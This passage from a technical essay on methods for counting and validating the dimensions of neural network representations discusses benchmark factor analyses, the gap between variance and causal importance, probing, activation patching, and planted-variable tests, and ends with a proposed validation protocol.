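The number of models can overstate the evidence. Kearns's 4,395 models have only 64 distinct architectures, and developers often make many versions of one base model by training it further. If all models with the same architecture had identical scores, the sample would effectively contain 64 models. The fifth-largest random eigenvalue for 19 tests would then be about 1.4 instead of 1.06, and the eigenvalue of a weak fifth factor might no longer exceed it. Real variants do differ, so the effective number of models is between 64 and 4,395. Kearns describes a 2024 study of the same leaderboard in which Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, reducing the sample from 3,862 to 591.

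Maimon and colleagues' stability test removes 30 per cent of the models at random. This leaves most model families represented, so a factor that depends on one large family would usually survive. Leaving out whole families would be a better test.

In Burnell and colleagues' data, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, largely determine the reasoning factor. They score 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while the next highest score is 1.04 and most are below zero. Together they account for 78 per cent of the total variance in the reasoning scores. They were also the largest models in the sample known to have been trained both to follow instructions and on human feedback, so the factor might describe the effect of that training on a large model. The tasks with the highest loadings test whether a model avoids common misconceptions and social stereotypes, which fits this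 interpretation at least as well as the label "reasoning". Burnell and colleagues suggest, however, that these tasks also require reasoning.

Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. A factor structure estimated from one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

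### Model size and rotation

In both Burnell and colleagues' data and Kearns's, the largest factor is related to model size. Kearns argues that this factor is a proxy for size, not a capability. In his first model, which ignores size, one factor accounts for 72 per cent of the shared variance. In his preferred model, which includes the parameter count, the two largest factors account for 41 and 36 per cent.

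The evidence does not support this explanation well. Between these models, Kearns both added size and transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve. A version with the transformed scores but without size has almost the same factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, so adding size cannot have removed the dominant factor. Subtracting the effect of size also leaves the tests with a great deal in common, since the largest eigenvalue falls only from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a total of 19. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it ignores how much text a model was trained on.

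The share of variance that each factor accounts for also depends on rotation. As in probabilistic PCA, rotating the factors and adjusting the loadings to match doesn't change the fit. Suppose four tests all load 0.7 on one factor, while on a second factor two load 0.3 and the other two load −0.3. The first factor accounts for 84 per cent of the shared variance and looks like general ability. Rotating both factors by 45 degrees gives each pair of tests its own factor, with loadings of 0.71 on that factor and 0.28 on the other. Each factor now accounts for 50 per cent of the shared variance, and the two look like equal abilities.

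Rotation leaves the number of factors at two, but the same scores are compatible with either one general ability plus a specialisation or two overlapping abilities. PCA always finds the direction of greatest variance first, which favours the first description. Most researchers who use factor analysis rotate towards loadings that are either large or close to zero, which favours the second. Conti and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming that each test depends on only one factor. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but the researcher supplies the assumption rather than inferring it from the scores.

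### From scores to activations

None of these studies measured activations, so they provide no direct evidence that a capability factor corresponds to anything inside a network. Kearns calls his model purely observational and leaves experiments on the internal mechanisms behind capabilities to future work.

Connecting the factor to a network's internals would be difficult even with access to every model, because a direction in one network has no obvious counterpart in another. The networks may differ in width and will have learned different coordinates. A researcher would first need an internal measurement that means the same thing in every network, and could then check whether it correlates with the factor across models.

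Burnell and colleagues propose enlarging their sample by removing parts of existing models and testing each altered version on the same benchmarks. If all the versions came from one network, the factors would show which abilities tend to fail together when parts of that network are missing. The number of factors would depend on which parts the researchers removed, but it would at least describe a single network.

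## How can one test whether a counted dimension is used?

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1, and the network's output is three times the second. PCA assigns 99 per cent of the variance to the first coordinate. Probabilistic PCA, which can fit at most one component here, selects that coordinate and treats the second as noise. But changing the first coordinate has no effect on the output, while changing the second by 1 changes the output by 3.

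When the output is a weighted sum of uncorrelated directions, each direction contributes its variance times its squared weight to the output's variance. A dimension count based on activations uses only the variances, so the weights have to come from a separate experiment.

Trained networks can show the same mismatch. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of a list of binary numbers, one a simple linear function of the list and the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer before the output served both in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of that layer's variance and the hard one about 5 per cent, and the leading principal components showed no clear trace of the hard feature. Training the hard feature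 first narrowed the gap, so the variance a feature explains depends partly on the order in which the network learns the features. The original paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), therefore defines the variance a feature explains separately from its contribution to the output.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that two of 768 directions held 90 per cent of the variance after the fourth block of the language model GPT-2. Keeping only the eight leading directions in the middle blocks preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but raised the perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the perplexity was still 145. The low-variance directions clearly matter collectively. Salfati's explanation is less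 convincing. He defines importance as variance times sensitivity and finds that small disturbances have about the same effect in every direction. By that definition, importance should be concentrated in the same few directions as the variance, which is the opposite of his conclusion. The effects of small disturbances may be a poor guide to the effect of removing hundreds of directions at once.

### What a probe can read from the leading components

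A first test is to fit a linear probe to the top k principal components and see how its accuracy changes with k. *State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model of brain activity called Spectator. The model summarises three minutes of brain scans from a person watching a film in 2,048 numbers and predicts the next minute. A probe then converts the predicted numbers into brain activity. With all 2,048 dimensions, the probe explained 16.0 per cent of the variance in future activity and 5.5 per cent of the variance in the difference between two viewings of the same film by the same person.

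Twelve components were enough to reach 50 per cent of each score, and 48 were enough to reach 80 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent took 96 components for future activity and 128 for the difference between viewings. The figure of "about 100 dimensions" therefore depends on choosing a 90 per cent threshold.

As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the probe to random subspaces of the same size. On the difference between viewings, 32 random dimensions scored 1.5 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the top 32 components. The random dimensions hold on average only 1.6 per cent of the variance, yet they recover more than a quarter of the full score. This is possible because projecting any given direction onto a random 32-dimensional subspace preserves about an eighth of its length. A probe can multiply the projection by eight, so only noise prevents it from recovering the variable completely.

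Wei and colleagues refitted the probe but left Spectator unchanged. Their result therefore measures how many dimensions a probe needs to read the state, but doesn't show how many Spectator needs to make its forecasts.

The number of components a probe needs also need not equal the number of dimensions of the variable it reads. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random according to fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best possible predictor computes a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. With three states, the belief has only two free coordinates, because the probabilities add up to one. The probe could read the belief well from nine components in some early and late layers,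 but it needed 243 of the 2,048 components to read it almost perfectly from the second layer onward.

### Removing and replacing directions

To test use, one has to change the activations and let the rest of the network run. If d is a direction of length 1, h the activation vector and m its mean, removing the direction means replacing h by

h − d dᵀ(h − m)

This sets the coordinate along d to its average. Replacing it means running the network on a second input, with activation vector h′, and copying over only that coordinate:

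h + d dᵀ(h′ − h)

For k perpendicular directions, a matrix with those directions as columns takes the place of d. Replacement is usually easier to interpret, because the network really produces the new coordinate, and because one can predict from the second input how the output should change.

Dai and colleagues tested 1,024 pairs of sequences with different most probable hidden states. In the first sequence of each pair, they replaced either the whole activation vector or only its top eight components with those from the second, or made the smallest change that would make the probe's output match the second sequence's belief. In the later layers, all three replacements moved the prediction towards the one appropriate for the second sequence. In the first three layers, when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even replacing the whole vector failed to do this, although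 the probe decoded the belief well. A likely reason is that later layers still got information about the earlier symbols from those symbols' own positions, which the replacement did not change.

In the same study, Dai and colleagues found that a model can represent information it doesn't use. In both kinds of sequence they compared, a prediction based only on the latest symbol was easy to read from the model's representation. Replacing that prediction changed the output when the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, but had essentially no effect when the model had to combine evidence over a long stretch.

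In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief accurately, but no replacement produced the expected prediction. Copying the whole vector at the last layer reproduces the model's own output on the second sequence, so the failure probably means that OLMo does not base its predictions on the belief. This fits its poor performance on the task.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

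A change in output is not enough to show that a dimension is used. Suppose the output is 2h₁ − h₂ and two inputs differ by 3 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Copying both coordinates from one input to the other changes the output by 6 − 4 = 2, but copying only the first changes it by 6. A search over all directions for the largest effect would find a change of 6.6.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this happens in practice. On a film-review task, a direction trained to change the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of copying the whole vector just before the output. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When they trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead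 of rewarding larger changes, most of the excess disappeared.

Copying one direction of a vector from one input to another can change the output even when copying the whole vector doesn't. For example, one coordinate might differ by 4 between two inputs but not affect the output, while a second coordinate is the same for both inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Copying only the diagonal direction between these coordinates moves each by 2, so the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, although Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether it explains one published case. Copying the whole vector exposes the illusion in this example because the output stays the same.

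Dimension-counting methods are less prone to this problem than trained searches because they choose their directions without looking at the output. Their results still need to be compared with the whole-vector effect and a suitable random control. Since the effects of perpendicular parts add up, copying k random dimensions out of p produces on average k/p of the whole effect. For eight dimensions out of 2,048, that is 0.4 per cent, so almost any sensible choice of dimensions will beat it.

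A stricter control moves the representation along a random direction by as much as the whole vector would have moved. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used this control to test how language models choose between values that hold in different contexts, such as inside and outside a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, a single random direction scored 0.58, where 1 means full control of the choice. A learned subspace reached full control with four dimensions, so the gain from learning is the difference from 0.58. Four dimensions are enough to control the choice, but the model may normally use more.

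*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples of used dimensions. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to predict where the line will break. The researchers averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve, and six components held 95 per cent of their variance. The researchers then removed the leading components and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the leading components had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions alone, changed where the model broke the line.

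All six linear dimensions thus represent one variable, the character count. The researchers warn that a subspace found by PCA may in general also contain other features, so removing it could disrupt more than the variable of interest.

Removal can also miss a dimension that the network uses. The invented network in the first section stores its sum on two circles. If later layers could recover the sum from either circle, removing just one would leave every answer intact, so both would look unused unless they were removed together.

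### Planting a variable in the data

Intervening on the counted dimensions shows whether the network uses them, but not whether the count is correct. Checking the count requires knowing the true number in advance, and the simplest way is to build that number into the training data.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, illustrate the need for such a check. They define a layer's causal dimensionality by how evenly the output's sensitivity spreads over directions. A direction can therefore count even if the activations never vary along it, which is the opposite of PCA's omission. They estimated the quantity indirectly, by counting influential entries in sparse autoencoders of increasing size and extrapolating. This gave 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The interval ran from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice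 the layer's width.

The paper's own planted test had 500 features in 64 dimensions, and 50 of those features affected the output. The method recovered none of the 50 directions in any of 24 runs. Even random directions in 64 dimensions would occasionally have met the loosest criterion, a cosine similarity of 0.3, so the test may contain an error. With or without an error, the test does not support the estimate for Gemma.

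In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) planted a more realistic variable. He had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, and at every token he pushed the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The direction depended on a hidden state. The eight possible states formed a ring, and at each token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

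Because he knew the transition probabilities and Gemma's predictions under each push, he could calculate the best possible belief about the hidden state at every token. A probe on the new model's activations explained 49 per cent of the variance in this belief. It identified the state correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

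A control model trained on text in which the state could jump to any other state reached 41 per cent and about 52 per cent. Most of the probe's success therefore came from distinguishing the eight styles of text, and only a small part from information about the ring.

### One variable, eight states, seven coordinates

A belief over eight states has seven free coordinates because its eight probabilities must sum to one. If the states form a ring, two of these coordinates correspond to a wave with one cycle around the ring, two to a wave with two cycles, two to a wave with three, and one to a pattern that alternates between neighbouring states.

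An observer who confuses a state mainly with its neighbours has beliefs that change smoothly around the ring, so most of their variance lies in the slowest wave. Suppose that each state is equally often the most probable one and that the belief always has the same shape around it:

| Belief in the most probable state | In each neighbour | In each state two steps away | Variance in the two slowest directions |
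|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 62% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 86% |

All seven directions have some variance in every row, but how many a method finds depends on the noise and the sample size. For example, a layer of width 768 might store the eight probabilities of the last row along perpendicular directions, with noise of variance 0.01 in every direction. By my calculation, BIC for probabilistic PCA would keep two components with 10,000 vectors, five with 100,000 and seven with a million. Seven is the correct number of linear dimensions, but there is still only one planted variable.

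Two leading components showed the ring in the ideal observer's beliefs. The new model's average activations for the eight states also formed a ring at first, but this could have come from traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change of state, the ring no longer appeared in the top two components. A pair of directions arranged in ring order explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages, not much more than the 29 per cent (two sevenths) expected for an arbitrary ordering. However, the true order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders, and it did not stand out in either control model. A method that kept only the two largest components would have missed the ring, the one structure known to be there.

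Jerpelea did no intervention experiments, so his results don't establish that the model uses the belief. It probably does, because it was trained only to predict text and the hidden state helps with that.

When a test plants several variables, the correct count depends on how the network combines them. The five factors in *Transformers learn factored representations*, each with two free coordinates, took up about ten dimensions because the network stored them separately. Storing a probability for every combination would have taken 242. In a variant where random tokens replaced some of the originals, storing the factors separately lost useful information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, then slowly expanded. The correct count can therefore change during training even when the number of planted factors is fixed.

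### A proposed test for dimension-counting methods

The parts needed for a validation already exist. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested its method on simulated data while varying the true number of dimensions, their overlap and the amount of noise. For layers with more features than dimensions, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with more than 16,000 known feature directions. One type of autoencoder reconstructed these activations better without finding the true features, so good reconstruction does not show that a method has found them.

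The following protocol is a proposal that combines such planted data with interventions. It is not an established procedure.

1. Plant one, two or three independent eight-state variables in artificial sequences, and train several small networks to report the current state of each. Compare their accuracy with an ideal observer's, and exclude any variable that a network failed to learn.
2. Before counting, write down the possible correct answers. Two variables need 14 coordinates if stored separately and 63 if stored jointly. Three need 21 or 511.
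3. Run the counting method on samples of 1,000 to a million activation vectors, taking one vector from each sequence so that they are independent. Repeat this with several levels of added noise, including noise that differs between directions, and with an untrained copy of the network.
4. Copy the whole activation vector between pairs of sequences that differ in one planted variable, then only the counted dimensions, then everything else. Compare the results with random subspaces of the same size, moved equally far.
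5. Copy and remove the counted dimensions one at a time and in groups, and record which answers change.
6. Freeze the network up to the layer under study and retrain the later layers to report only some of the variables. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

A method passes the counting part if its answer settles on one of the numbers from step 2 as the sample grows. More noise may delay this but should not change the final number. In step 4, the counted dimensions should reproduce nearly all of the whole vector's effect, say 90 per cent, and the rest of the vector should have little effect.

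In step 5, a single component from probabilistic PCA may mix two planted variables, and the seven coordinates of one variable should affect the same answer. Grouping dimensions by the answers they change could therefore recover the number of variables from the number of coordinates. Testing groups also detects duplicate copies, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Fourteen dimensions have 91 pairs and 16,383 possible groups.

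For a nonlinear method such as a GPLVM, a latent dimension corresponds to a path through activation space instead of a fixed direction. The experimenter would change the latent coordinate, calculate the activation vectors the fitted model predicts before and after the change, and add their difference to the real activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues did nearly the same thing when they replaced the average activation for one character count with the average for another.

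Step 6 separates storage from use most directly, because retraining the later layers changes what the network uses but leaves the dimension count unchanged. If the later layers used to output three variables but now output one, copying the dimensions of the other two should no longer change any answer. If the intervention test still shows that all three are in use, it has failed. A counting method also fails if someone presents its unchanged number as a count of what the network uses.
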